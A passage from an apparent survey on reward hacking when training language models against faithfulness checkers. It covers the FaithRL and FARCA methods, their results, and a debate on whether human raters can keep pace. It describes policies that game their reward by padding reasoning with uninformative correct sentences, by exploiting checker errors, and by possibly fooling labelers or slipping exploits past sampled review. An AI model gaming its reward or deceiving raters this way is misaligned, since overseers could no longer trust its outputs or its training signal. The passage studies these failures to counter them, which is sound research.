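Another fix is to score the reasoning itself. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small models that reason in writing before answering questions about a passage. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 67.4% of answers about news articles were faithful to the article, but only 6.0% of the reasoning texts had no unfaithful sentences. Many of those sentences had little to do with the answer. In the reasoning steps that mattered most, 39.1% of the texts had no errors.

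Rewarding only correct answers made this model's answers more faithful but its reasoning less so. To test whether the unfaithful reasoning mattered, Nie and colleagues took cases with a correct answer and an unfaithful step and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about that step. The test was severe because they kept the most damaging of five questions for each case. The model gave an unfaithful answer 59.5% of the time.

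Nie and colleagues' method, FaithRL, uses a consistency checker to score every sentence of the reasoning. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. If it is right, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones get −1. The policy soon exploited this by adding correct sentences that contributed nothing. They therefore deducted 0.2 for each time the policy had repeated the same earlier sentence almost word for word, so a third repetition would earn 0.4 instead of 1. A separate penalty discouraged repeated phrases.

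FaithRL also rewrites faulty reasoning during training. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the method keeps the text before it and has the policy continue from there. Both versions go into the group of answers that GRPO compares. If the original earns R and the new version R′, the total can be split as follows:

- Shared beginning: (R + R′)/2
- Original continuation: −(R′ − R)/2
- New continuation: +(R′ − R)/2

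With R = −1 and R′ = +1, the shared beginning gets 0, the faulty continuation gets −1 and the new one gets +1, so the reward is nonzero only where the two versions differ.

The next table shows results for the DeepSeek model, averaged over five question sets. Another language model judged faithfulness, and accuracy is an F1 score.

| Training | Faithful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
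| Reward for the answer | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without rewriting | 67.2% | 54.3 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for uninformative steps | 77.9% | 61.1 |

Step rewards without rewriting barely improved faithfulness over the untrained model. Most of the gain depended on giving the policy a better continuation to compare with the faulty one. Among responses with correct answers, the full method also cut the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning from 21.0% to 7.5%, as measured by a model that had not supplied the rewards.

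More detailed scoring can still be exploited. The penalty catches sentences that closely resemble earlier ones, but a policy could add many different true statements that do not help answer the question. The checker can also be wrong about any sentence, and scoring each one gives the policy more verdicts to learn from.

### Testing a verdict by removing the evidence

One way to limit the damage from a fallible checker is to trust some of its verdicts less. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, split reasoning into single facts and test whether the checker's verdict on each depends on the evidence. The checker first scores a fact with all the evidence, giving a probability h. The method then removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and scores it again. The reliability weight is

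w = σ((|r − r′| − 0.16) / 0.2)

where r = 2h − 1 is the original score, r′ is the score after the removal, and σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The words that state the fact then receive the advantage

(1 − w)·A + w·r·|A|

where A is the advantage of the whole answer under GRPO.

The checker's verdict counts for much less when it hardly depends on the evidence. Suppose the answer did badly and A is −1, but the checker gives one fact a probability of 0.9, so r is 0.8. If removing the evidence lowers the probability to 0.3, then w is 0.99 and the fact's words get an advantage of +0.79. If the probability falls only to 0.88, then w is 0.35 and the advantage is −0.36.

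Xie and colleagues first tested the idea on reasoning about 100 questions. For all three checkers, verdicts that changed more when the key evidence was removed agreed more often with human labels. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with the method. The model averaged 25.4 on four hallucination tests, compared with 23.2 after training that rewarded only the answer and its format. With every weight set to 1, the score was 24.4, so the removal test accounts for a little under half of the gain.

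The test should help against empty phrases, which some checkers accept whatever the source contains. But an empty claim that scores the same with and without the evidence still has a weight of 0.31, so it keeps almost a third of its credit.

The method measures only whether a verdict depends on the evidence, so it can miss cases where the checker interpreted that evidence incorrectly. This makes errors caused by word overlap harder to catch. If the checker accepts a claim that reverses who paid whom, removing the overlapping evidence sentence would lower the score sharply, and the method would treat the false verdict as reliable. Copied sentences would also pass with a high weight. A correct claim supported by two evidence sentences might get a low weight, since removing only one of them leaves the claim supported. Xie and colleagues did not test these cases.

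### Whether human feedback can keep up

People could also correct the judge while training continues, though researchers disagree about how far this solves the problem. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay for the nonprofit FAR.AI, Gleave (2023) argues that a policy has an incentive to exploit any model that supplies its reward. Corrections help, but the policy may find new errors faster than people can label them. It may also learn to fool the labelers.

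The opposing view is that a reward model only has to score the current policy's outputs correctly, not every possible text. When the policy starts to exploit an error, examples appear among the outputs that people rate. Their ratings correct the reward model, and training continues. On this view, using a less robust reward model mainly means paying for more human ratings. Larger models have tended to need fewer examples to learn a task, so this expense might fall over time. A KL penalty also slows the policy's movement towards texts that nobody has rated yet.

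How many human ratings this takes depends on how well each correction generalises. If one rating teaches the reward model to reject a whole class of exploits, the number of ratings might grow in proportion to the number of classes. If people have to label most exploits one by one, the number could grow exponentially, and it would be simpler to drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. The retraining experiments described earlier give mixed evidence, since retraining stopped Adv-RM's attack on reward models but did not fully protect a hardened judge from a new search.

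People who check samples of the outputs may also notice an exploit late. If they read a random 1% of 100,000 outputs, they would see an exploit that appears in one output per thousand only once on average, and would probably miss one that was ten times rarer. By the time an exploit is common enough to notice, the policy has already been rewarded for it many times. The problem is likely to be worst when developers train a model to do more than the people in its training data could, because such training takes many steps and the people rating the outputs may not recognise a wrong answer.

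Developers could reduce this risk by restoring an earlier version of the policy after each correction and retraining it with the improved reward model. The final policy would then keep nothing it had learned from the exploit. This method would be slow, but developers could use the extra time to measure how much the reward model's weaknesses delay training.

People also disagree about how much harm a temporary exploit does. Optimists think it mostly produces poor outputs, which give companies a commercial reason to fix it early. Others worry that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could teach a model habits that later training hides instead of removing. The experiments on entailment judges do not settle this, because nearly all of them kept the judge fixed while the policy trained. They show what a policy can learn without corrections, but not how often people would need to intervene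 to prevent it.
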